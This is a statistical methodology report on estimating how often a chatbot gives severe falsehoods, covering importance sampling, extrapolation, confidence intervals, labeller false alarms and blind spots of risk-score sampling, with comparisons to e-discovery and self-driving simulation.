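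Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this opening. Its estimates varied between runs by about a quarter more than those from direct sampling would, so the 10- to 20-fold saving doesn't hold everywhere. Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied at least as much as those from a random sample of the same size would on two types of harmful request, which Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. On a third type, with a compliance rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much. These comparisons rest on only five runs each.

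Weighted Ensemble is also useful to auditors because they may revise their definition of a severe falsehood after seeing real cases. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic after they had drawn their samples. With the lowest threshold, two methods that used altered distributions underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were 1–14% off. A log sample that includes some random draws can also be used with a new definition, although the checked answers need new labels.

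### Extrapolating to rates too low to observe

Researchers can also extrapolate from altered models to estimate the original model's failure rate. Suppose a strongly altered model fails 10% of the time, a less altered one 1% and a barely altered one 0.1%. If the amount of alteration falls in equal steps down to the original, the trend suggests a rate of 0.01% for the original. This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line where it can't be measured.

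*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* does this with answers from a single altered model. Let a be the amount of alteration, r(a) the failure rate at that amount and s the slope of the line. Then

$$\ln r(0)\approx \ln r(a)-a\,s$$

The slope, s, is calculated from the token probabilities of the failures in the batch. It is the average rate at which each failure's exact answer becomes less likely as the alteration shrinks. With a failure rate of 12%, an a of 5 and a slope of 1.8, the estimated failure rate for the original model is about 1.5 in 100,000. If the correct slope is 2.0, the true rate is about a third of that.

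In the tests, an open model wrote short pieces of code that could contain security flaws, and a program judged the results. Each estimate needed 1,024 labelled answers, plus unlabelled ones to choose the amount of alteration. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and measuring rates that low by direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

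Importance sampling was a little more accurate than extrapolation on very short code, where each failure took a single form. There, the version that used a labelled pilot to choose its altered model was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed four times as many labels. On longer code, the same flaw could take several forms, and sometimes the altered model rarely produced the form that the original model did. In one such case, importance sampling gave estimates that were too low by a factor of 60 to 80, while extrapolation was 31% too high. In another, one unusual example raised an importance-sampling estimate to 11 times the true rate.

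Extrapolation also produced large errors, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. More labels would not correct such errors if the extrapolated trend is not actually a straight line. An auditor also cannot tell from the batch which method to trust, because that depends on whether the altered model's failures resemble the original's, which only direct sampling can establish.

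Researchers have used a different kind of extrapolation to get from test queries to deployment. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues that did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Angell and colleagues used a related calculation. If a share b of queries have a failure probability above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one of them in n queries is

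$$1-(1-b)^n$$

If an output occurs on average once in 1,000 queries, a thousand new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, and the result is only weak evidence that the estimates would work for requests on new subjects.

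### Models behind an interface

Outside auditors usually see only a commercial model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting to estimate rare events from such answers alone. They build prompts from 40 tokens using a small open model, which gives them an exactly defined distribution of prompts. They then keep the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, vary those prompts, and repeat.

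For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally the target of 20,000. After 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.034%. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues checked four other estimates against direct sampling and found close agreement on average.

These probabilities are for artificial prompts, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model to build the prompts changed some estimates for open models by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

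### What carries over to falsehoods

Nearly all of these experiments used labels that cost little or nothing. A computer can compare a token with its target, count the length of an answer or run a test on code, and a model can judge whether a reply is harmful. Checking facts at $86 an answer would make the same designs expensive:

| Study | What made the event rare | Access needed | Scored outputs per estimate | Cost at $86 each |
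|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Model weights | 65,536 | $5.6 million |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Model weights | 500–1,000 | $43,000–86,000 |
| Liu and colleagues (Weighted Ensemble) | Answers | Activations | 14,336 | $1.2 million |
| ALE | Answers | Token probabilities from two versions | 1,024 | $88,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Prompts and answers | 200–3,700 | $17,000–318,000 |

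Each figure covers only one prompt for the two methods that use altered models and for most tests of Weighted Ensemble. The auditor's total of 5,000 checks would be enough for at most ten of Angell and colleagues' estimates.

Splitting is also harder to apply to falsehoods because it needs a score that rises as an answer gets closer to failure. Length works well because an answer must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. But an answer doesn't move gradually from a dose of 5 mg to a dose of 50 mg. Dorman and colleagues suggest steering the sampling with a cheap measure that correlates with the expensive one. For falsehoods, the cheap measure could be the disagreement between repeated answers or the verdict of an automated fact-checker, and people would check only the final answers. Dorman and colleagues didn't test this idea, because their experiments used the same measure to steer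 the sampling and to evaluate the final answers.

A model altered to make things up more often may also make up different things from the original. If the original occasionally gives a child the adult dose, but the altered version mostly invents drug names, the batch will contain many falsehoods but almost no dosing errors of that kind. The code experiments suggest that reweighting could then produce a badly wrong estimate, and falsehoods can take many more forms than a security flaw in a few lines of code.

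Search and reasoning also complicate the weights. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason first. They propose including the reasoning in the probability calculation, but that could add thousands of tokens, and small differences between the probabilities from the two versions of the model would compound across them. If the model searches the web, the two versions may also read different pages.

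These methods are most promising for a short list of important questions with known answers. Once an expert writes down the safe dose range for a common painkiller, a program can check thousands of answers at almost no cost. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can distinguish between models that look equally accurate. On one type of mathematics problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

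Knowing the precise rate for one question, however, helps little in estimating the population rate. Suppose 1,000 of the million logged queries are about this painkiller, and the model gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers. That question would account for about one of the 300 severe falsehoods in the log, and the auditor would still have to estimate the other 299 by sampling the log.

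## How wide should the error margin be, and what do labelling mistakes do to it?

The typical audit with the square-root split found 11 falsehoods in the high-risk group, one in the medium-risk group and none in the low-risk group. Its estimate was 0.027%, with a calculated standard error of 0.0099 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.008% to 0.047%.

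That interval contains the true rate of 0.03%, but if the auditor repeated the audit many times, only about 86% of the intervals would contain it. In nearly all the misses, the auditor finds no severe falsehoods in the medium- and low-risk groups and ten or fewer in the high-risk group, and the whole interval lies below 0.03%.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The factor of 1.96 is right only if estimates from repeated audits would follow a bell curve, which they don't when there are only a few heavily weighted finds. The larger problem is that a group with no finds adds nothing to the estimate or to the calculated standard error, so both come out too low.

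*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also fails on small benchmarks, even without weighting. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the model's true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width.

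They consider the formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. This audit covers 5,000 answers but has only 12 finds, so the formula may not be adequate here.

The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. It draws many new samples from the checked answers and measures how much the estimate varies between them. If the checked answers from the low-risk group include no severe falsehoods, the new samples won't include any from that group either, so its estimated rate will be zero every time. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks.

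YouTube's simulations cover the weighted case. With 1,000 videos, finding no violations in the low-risk bucket made the standard error 40% too small. With 10,000, Liu expected 6.7 violations in that bucket. About a third of the time there were five or fewer, and the standard error was then at least 9% too small. A second simulation used five risk buckets resembling YouTube's data. The usual intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos, and when they missed the true rate, they were usually too low.

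### Combining the groups

If W is a group's share of use, n the number of answers checked in it and k the number of severe falsehoods found, the post-stratified estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{PS}=\sum_g W_g\,\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

The ordinary weighted estimator divides by the number of draws the auditor expected in each group, whereas post-stratification divides by the number actually checked. Dividing by the number checked corrects for unfinished labelling and for drawing slightly too many queries from one group by chance. When errors are rare, the second correction makes little difference, cutting the variance by about 0.1% in the running example.

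Post-stratification can't correct for missing labels when the chance that a label is missing depends on the answer itself. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't settle 29% of claims. Suppose that, in every group, an auditor's labellers can't settle 29% of answers overall but can't settle half of the severe falsehoods, because those are harder to check. The estimate for each group would then be 30% too low. Liu advises waiting until few labels are missing before calculating the rate.

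Post-stratification also doesn't widen the interval for an empty group. The Wilson interval does. It includes every true rate p that is compatible with the observed rate p̂, using the standard error that p itself would imply:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a sample of n answers finds no falsehoods, the usual formula gives an upper limit of zero, but the Wilson interval runs up to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated samples of 15 to 100 yes-or-no results and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 83% of the time with the usual formula and 95% of the time with Wilson's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern, with Wilson's coverage never falling below 89%.

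An auditor with several groups could calculate a 95% Wilson interval for each and add up the weighted limits. The total would be too wide, because the true rates are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges in all the groups at once. The stratified Wilson interval, which Yan and Su proposed in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, uses a smaller z in each group:

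$$z_s=1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2v_g}}{\sum_g W_g\sqrt{v_g}},\qquad v_g=\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g}$$

This is the z at which the groups' ordinary margins would add up to the ordinary margin for the whole estimate. For the typical audit, it is 1.40:

| Risk group | Severe falsehoods found | Wilson limits for the group | Contribution to the overall upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 in 1,130 | 0.64% to 1.48% | 0.030 points |
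| Medium | 1 in 2,273 | 0.012% to 0.162% | 0.029 points |
| Low | 0 in 1,597 | 0% to 0.123% | 0.098 points |
| All | 12 in 5,000 | 0.015% to 0.157% | 0.157 points |

The interval is more than three times as wide as the usual one, and most of its upper limit comes from the low-risk group, where the audit found no severe falsehoods. Over repeated audits, about 97% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Another 1,600 checks in the low-risk group would cost about $138,000 and, if they also found none, would roughly halve that group's contribution to the upper limit.

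Liu found that this interval worked well for YouTube, with coverage slightly above 95%. Two simpler fixes worked less well because they add imaginary results to each group, which raises the estimates of rare rates. The Jeffreys interval in effect adds half a find, which in the example's low-risk group would add 0.025 percentage points and almost double the estimate. The Agresti-Coull interval adds about two finds, or 0.1 points.

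Auditors who use existing software should check what it calculates. *R/prop_ci.R*, part of a package for the statistics software R, includes the stratified Wilson interval. Unless the user supplies the groups' shares, it uses weights that make the interval narrow. It also reports the raw share of finds as the estimate, which here would be 0.24%, well outside the interval. If no group has any finds, it stops with an error.

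Shekhar and Xu (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, estimate what fraction of the money in a set of accounts is misstated, using a predictive score to help choose transactions. Their intervals don't rely on a bell curve and remain valid as the sample grows, so the auditor can stop once the interval is narrow enough. If the score turns out to be useless, the method gradually stops using it.

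### False alarms in a rare-event audit

So far the labeller has been right every time. Suppose instead that the labeller catches a share r of the true cases and raises a false alarm on a share f of the harmless answers. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

At a θ of 0.03% and an r of 90%, even an f of 0.1% raises the measured rate to 0.127%, more than four times the true rate. False alarms inflate the estimate by roughly f/θ, which grows without limit as θ shrinks, while missed cases can lower it by at most the share missed, here 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises in Pinterest's figures as suspect until someone has checked the labels.

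Weighting makes the problem harder to notice. On average, the audit would produce these results:

| Risk group | True cases flagged | False alarms | Each flag adds | True cases' total | False alarms' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10.2 | 1.1 | 0.002 points | 0.018 points | 0.002 points |
| Medium | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.008 points | 0.008 points | 0.018 points |
| Low | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.050 points | 0.001 points | 0.080 points |
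| All | 11.2 | 5.0 | | 0.027 points | 0.100 points |

False alarms account for almost four-fifths of the estimate, even though more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are true cases. About 80% of audits would include at least one false alarm in the low-risk group. Each of these adds 0.05 points to the estimate, while a false alarm in the high-risk group adds only 0.002.

In the low-risk group, this labeller's measured rate is about 80 times the true one. Testing the labeller on high-risk answers wouldn't reveal this, because at a true rate of 1% its missed cases and false alarms almost exactly cancel, giving a measured rate of 0.999%.

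False alarms also undo the benefit of targeting. With the square-root split, they raise the standard error of the measured rate to 0.066 points, compared with 0.050 points for a random sample of the same size. The split takes few draws from the low-risk group because true cases are scarce there, but false alarms are not scarce in that group, and each one drawn gets a large weight.

Published figures suggest that an f of 0.1% may be hard to achieve. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, taking the majority vote of three human reviewers cut the false-alarm rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high. However, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company deliberately fills such sets with rare content and borderline cases. The rate on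 ordinary content should therefore be lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an automated grader with web access agreed with human reviewers on 75% of factual claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the humans had missed, so human labels are imperfect too. This comparison covered errors of any severity. A labeller who must also judge whether an error is dangerous should raise fewer false alarms.

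### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows r and f, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, subtracting 0.1% from 0.127% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.03%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's simulations of a mediocre judge, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

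Those intervals have to include the uncertainty in r and f, which the auditor estimates from answers with trusted labels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{measured}})+\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)+(1-\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}$$

For a rare event, θ² is so small that the uncertainty in r barely matters, but the uncertainty in f counts nearly in full. To estimate an f of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.0125 points, the same as the original audit's sampling error, the auditor would need about 64,000 harmless answers with trusted labels, which would cost $5.5 million at $86 each. Even if the auditor found no false alarms in 5,000 harmless answers, f could still be 0.06% by the rule of three, twice the true rate.

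Even if f is known exactly, the estimate is still unreliable, because the number of false alarms in each group varies by chance. The corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.073 points and would fall below zero in about two audits out of five. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, and sets negative results to zero. Doing so here would make a very noisy audit look like evidence that the model is safe.

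An auditor might try to save money by having a model label a huge sample and using human labels only to correct its mistakes. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. By their formula, at a true rate of 0.03%, a model that catches 90% of severe falsehoods would need an f below about 0.02%. They also tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, where true rates near one half make the corresponding condition much easier to meet, and none of the judges met it.

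A high Youden's J, a standard measure of judge quality equal to r − f, does not ensure an accurate measured rate when events are rare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J because the correction becomes unstable when J is small. But the labeller in the example has an excellent J of 0.899 and still produces a measured rate four times too high. For rare events, f has to be small compared with the true rate.

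Fiedler's warning about reusing r and f across models applies here. In a test on biology questions, a judge's J differed so much between two models that the correction reversed the sign of the difference in their accuracy, and the interval made the wrong result look reliable. An audit is even more sensitive to such differences. If a new chatbot version's writing style raises f from 0.1% to 0.13% and the auditor still subtracts the old figure, the corrected rate roughly doubles even though the new version is no more dangerous.

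An auditor who only has to show that the rate is below some limit α can move the limit instead of correcting the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares the measured rate with f + (r − f)α. For the labeller in the example, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.19%. This avoids dividing by r − f, but it relies on the same estimate of f.

### Deciding which labels to recheck

Pinterest estimates r and f by sending a random part of each sample to human reviewers and applying the same weights as in the main estimate. This matters because labellers may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.4% in the high-risk group and 0.02% elsewhere. The average in ordinary use is then 0.028%, but an unweighted average over the 5,000 sampled answers would be 0.106%. Subtracting the unweighted average from the measured rate of 0.055% would give a negative result.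 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates separately in each group, which requires trusted labels in all of them.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias gets close to the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the running example, f is almost four-fifths of the measured rate.

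The company also looks for days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the result. If the rate jumps, its software labels the same items again, and experts review the flagged items with the most influence on the estimate before anyone accepts the change. The false alarms they find are usually borderline cases rather than harmless content. An auditor of AI falsehoods should expect similar cases, where labellers disagree over whether an error such as the invented ambulance fee is serious enough to count.

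A few labels can change a result even when all labels have equal weight. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that changing seven of 600 labels erased one difference between two groups of model answers. In a weighted audit, one label can be enough, so the auditor should recheck the low-risk flags first. Rechecking all 16 or so flagged answers would cost about $1,400, far less than estimating f precisely enough to correct for it.

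But rechecking only the flagged answers can never raise the estimate. If experts removed every false alarm in the example, the rate would fall from 0.127% to 0.027%, which is still 10% too low because the labeller missed a tenth of the true cases. If the labeller had missed half of them, the rate would fall to 0.015%, and the experts could not tell from the flagged answers that it was too low.

To find missed cases, experts have to recheck answers that the labeller passed. With an r of 90%, the sample contains about 1.2 missed severe falsehoods among nearly 5,000 passed answers, so finding one would take roughly 4,000 rechecks and cost $344,000. Experts could find one in about 1,000 rechecks if they concentrated on the high-risk group, but they would learn nothing about missed cases elsewhere.

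A cheaper test is to slip answers with known severe falsehoods into the labellers' queue and count how many they catch. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, particularly if the model's are plausible enough to fool both the labeller and the user.

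## What if the severe errors lie where nobody looked?

Rechecking labels can only correct mistakes about answers in the sample. The audit leaves about 995,000 answers unchecked, and four-fifths of them are in the low-risk group, where the auditor has little evidence of safety apart from the risk score.

Suppose the score is wrong about the low-risk group, which contains 300 severe falsehoods beyond the 10 already in the example. All 300 are confident mistakes about whether people can safely combine certain everyday medicines. These queries got low risk scores because the medicines are familiar and the model gives the same answer every time. The group now has 310 severe falsehoods among 800,000 queries, a rate of 0.039%, and the population rate is 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

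### No chance of selection, or a small one

If the auditor skips the low-risk group, the estimate stays at 0.029% whether the group contains 10, 310 or 100,000 severe falsehoods, so the results would not reveal the bias. A log that omits voice conversations has a similar effect, because those conversations have no chance of selection even before sampling starts.

If the chance of selection is small but positive, the estimate is right on average, but most single audits come out too low:

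| Severe falsehoods found in the low-risk group | Chance with 1,597 draws there | Average estimate | Chance with 50 draws there | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.03% | 98% | 0.03% |
| One | 33% | 0.08% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Two or more | 13% | 0.13% or more | 0.02% | 3.2% or more |

Repeating the audit helps if the group gets enough draws each time. Five audits with 1,597 draws each from the group have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe falsehood there, but reaching the same chance with 50 draws each would take 155 audits.

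One severe error found in this group nearly triples the estimate, so it will look like a labeling mistake. If a recheck confirms the label, the result has to stay in at its full weight, because removing such results as outliers is in effect the same as skipping the group.

### What a clean result leaves possible

Even if the 1,597 low-risk checks find nothing, up to 0.19% of low-risk answers could still be severe falsehoods, by the rule of three. Low-risk queries make up 80% of use, so these errors could add 0.15 percentage points to the population rate, or 1,500 severe falsehoods in the log. That is five times the 0.03% rate that such an audit typically reports.

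The same calculation works for any group without finds. If W is the group's share of use, w its importance weight, and n_g the number of the n checks that fell in it, the most the group could plausibly add is

$$\frac{3W}{n_g}=\frac{3w}{n}$$

With random sampling, the weight is 1 and the limit is the usual 3/n. The square-root split gives low-risk queries a weight of 2.5, so finding no severe falsehoods among them gives a limit 2.5 times as high as it would in a random sample of 5,000.

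| Design, with 5,000 draws | Low-risk draws | Audits that find none of the 310 | Most a clean low-risk group could add | Random sampling's variance divided by the design's, if the score is right | The same, if the score has missed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,000 | 21% | 0.06 points | 1 | 1 |
| Square-root split, half random | 2,799 | 34% | 0.09 points | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Square-root split, a fifth random | 2,078 | 45% | 0.12 points | 3.7 | 0.9 |
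| Square-root split | 1,597 | 54% | 0.15 points | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 90/9/1 split | 50 | 98% | 4.8 points | 0.3 | 0.02 |

A random sample of 5,000 with no severe falsehoods would put an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate in the whole population, so the design that best measures the expected errors is worse at limiting the unexpected ones. It can also be less precise than random sampling. If 300 errors are hidden in the low-risk group, the square-root split has a 38% higher variance.

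Keeping half the draws random works tolerably in both cases. An auditor with good evidence that the score works might keep only a fifth random, but one who has tested it mainly on ordinary falsehoods should keep more.

To show that the low-risk group adds no more than 0.03 percentage points to the severe-error rate, the auditor would need about 8,000 clean random checks there, at a cost of $688,000. Reporting a stratified Wilson interval is a cheaper precaution. In the typical audit, which finds 12 severe errors and none in the low-risk group, the usual interval stops at 0.047%, below the new true rate, while the stratified Wilson interval extends to 0.157% and includes it.

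### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have argued about this problem for years. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions. A keyword search or a trained classifier selects some for people to read. To check what it missed, lawyers can read a random sample of the rest and calculate the share that are relevant, which they call elusion.

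In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company should have to sample the documents its keyword search had not returned. The company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of the cost, and the court found the test reasonable. The court also remarked that lawyers may prefer not to learn the result, since it could hurt their case and lead to more costs. A chatbot developer who pays for its own audit has a similar reason not to examine the low-risk group too closely.

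The plaintiffs wanted a sample large enough for a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the required size as 2,399 documents and describes the field as having developed "an odd fixation" on that number. A two-point margin would be useless for severe falsehoods, since 2% of the low-risk group is 16,000 queries. A sample of 2,399 with no severe falsehoods would lower the limit on the group's rate to 0.125%, also at 95% confidence, but that still allows 1,000 severe falsehoods. If the group contained 310, a sample of that size would miss all of them 39% of the time.

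A search with a low elusion rate can still miss a large share of the relevant items. In the example, only 0.039% of low-risk answers are severe falsehoods, but those answers account for 52% of all severe falsehoods. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. A small error in the estimated elusion rate can cause a large error in estimated recall because the discard pile is so large.

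People who find plenty of what they want tend to think they have found most of it. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones, when they actually had 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have made them more confident. An auditor with 45 severe falsehoods from the high-risk group could easily make the same mistake.

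Checking only the discard pile can miss mistakes made by human reviewers. Lawyers at Redgrave LLP compared an AI review of about 45,000 documents on opioid marketing with a review by a team of 24 people, whose decisions trained a classifier as they worked. A sample from the classifier's discards contained nothing relevant, so the standard calculation gave the team a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, and the team's estimated recall fell to 64%. The team had read some relevant documents and wrongly rejected them, but the standard test sampled only documents that nobody had read. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that these mistakes also became training data for the classifier.

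The 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, because the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, but even the top of that range is far below 100%. The expert was also fallible. After reading the AI's reasons, he changed his mind about ten documents he had rejected, though nobody established whether his new judgments were right.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, cites a 2024 study with similar results. In five comparisons, sampling only the discards gave recall estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than sampling every pile. Some courts now require parties to sample every pile. In a lawsuit over insulin prices, one company proposed to sample only its discards. A New Jersey judge ordered it in April 2025 to sample the full set of documents, as eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to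 TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports.

An auditor of AI falsehoods can do the equivalent by having an independent expert recheck some answers from every risk group, including answers the labellers passed.

### Overlooked failures in self-driving tests

Engineers who simulate self-driving cars use importance sampling because crashes are rare. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a simulation can miss a whole kind of failure and still look precise.

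A simple case of their theorem uses a number drawn from a standard bell curve centred on zero, where a result above 3 or below −3 counts as a failure. The true probability of failure is 0.27%. A tester who knows only about the failures above 3 might move the centre of the curve to 3 and reweight the results. The estimate will then be very close to 0.135%, half the true figure, and the calculated error will be small, because only about one draw in a billion would land below −3. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 700,000.

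Arief and colleagues also ran a simulation with two separate failure regions. A method that searched for the best single bell curve settled on one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error was usually below 5%. The splitting method gave estimates 30–40% too low. Using two bell curves, one for each region, gave accurate estimates.

Their other test simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. Nobody knew the true crash probability. The single bell curve and splitting both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those from a mixture of 64 curves. That mixture can itself miss failures, which would make its estimate too low, so Arief and colleagues concluded that the two lower estimates were probably wrong.

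Their own method avoids this by calculating an upper limit instead of a single estimate. It assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure, so if the car crashes when the driver ahead brakes hard, it also crashes when that driver brakes harder. Queries to a language model have no such order. For instance, the tests with invented paintings and papers showed that a more obscure subject isn't always riskier.

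The more general remedy is to cover each region where failures may occur, as *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes for driving tests. But *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that finding every region can take too much computation and isn't always necessary. In the example, missing the low-risk group's severe falsehoods lowers the estimate by 3% if there are 10 of them and by half if there are 310. The auditor can't tell in advance which case applies.

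### Using a second, different risk score

An auditor can cover more kinds of failure by combining risk scores that tend to fail for different reasons. Scores based on page views and on disagreement between repeated answers both detect signs that a model is guessing, so neither would catch a confident mistake about a familiar medicine. A score based only on the potential harm of a mistake would rate a question about that medicine as high-risk, however reliable the model seemed. Disagreement with a separately trained model might also help.

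Suppose a second score picks out 40,000 of the low-risk queries, and these contain 180 of the 300 hidden errors. If the auditor moves 500 of the 1,597 low-risk draws to these queries, the share of audits that find no severe falsehoods in the low-risk group drops from 54% to 9%. If the second score is useless, the auditor is still as likely as before to find one. The drawback is that the other 760,000 queries get fewer draws. Even if the auditor finds no severe falsehoods in those draws, these queries could still add up to 0.21 percentage points to the overall rate, compared with 0.15 for the whole low-risk group before.

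If the auditor combines the scores by averaging them, a very low score can cancel a high one. It is safer to turn each score into its own proposal and split the draws between the proposals. With two proposals and an equal split, each query's chance of selection is at least half of what it would be under the proposal that gives it the higher chance.

### Confident mistakes

Researchers call an error an "unknown unknown" when a model is confident and wrong. Sampling that favours uncertain cases rarely reaches such errors.

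A model's accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors are made with high confidence. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), two types of model predicted with comparable accuracy which students would pass a course. One type made most of its mistakes with low confidence, and the other with high confidence.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to search for errors that a model makes with high confidence. In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search method sorts the confident predictions into clusters with similar features, checks one item from each, and then returns more often to clusters where it has found errors. It was soon checking mostly white chihuahuas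 and brown dogs, and rarely checked white cats.

This works only if the errors form clusters and the available features can describe them. Otherwise, Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no algorithm can do better than blind search. The method also needs a first find, and that is the hard part with severe falsehoods. Suppose the 300 hidden errors all lie among 2,000 queries about combining medicines, and the auditor has divided the low-risk group into 400 clusters of that size. Checking four answers from each cluster has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the 300, compared with 45% for 1,597 random draws. After the first find, though, another 20 checks in the same cluster would turn up three more on average. If the 300 were spread evenly over all the clusters, the first find would not help to locate the others.

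Lakkaraju and colleagues could also check 20% of the confident predictions. The same share of the low-risk group would be 160,000 answers, which would cost nearly $14 million to check.

Some severe items also look harmless until somebody learns the context. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) gives the example of a bribery case in which "chocolates" was a code word for a bribe. Until the lawyers worked that out, no feature of the documents mentioning chocolates would have put them in a suspicious cluster.

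### Asking people to find the gaps

People can look for errors that nobody thought to build into a score. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid online workers to find web pages that would fool a classifier for hate speech or one for adult content. The reward for a mistake was up to 50 cents, and it rose with the classifier's confidence. For comparison, students checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence:

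| Classifier | Mistakes among pages the workers submitted | Mistakes among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | More than 25% | 16% |

Sampling only low-confidence pages would have raised the values in the second column but found fewer of the high-confidence mistakes. A quarter of the mistakes the workers found were pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence.

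The workers also found different kinds of error from those in the sample. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on each set of mistakes, and each classifier worked fairly well on its own kind but poorly on the other. The errors the workers found therefore had something in common, which suggests that the workers had discovered whole areas where the original classifier failed, not just oddities.

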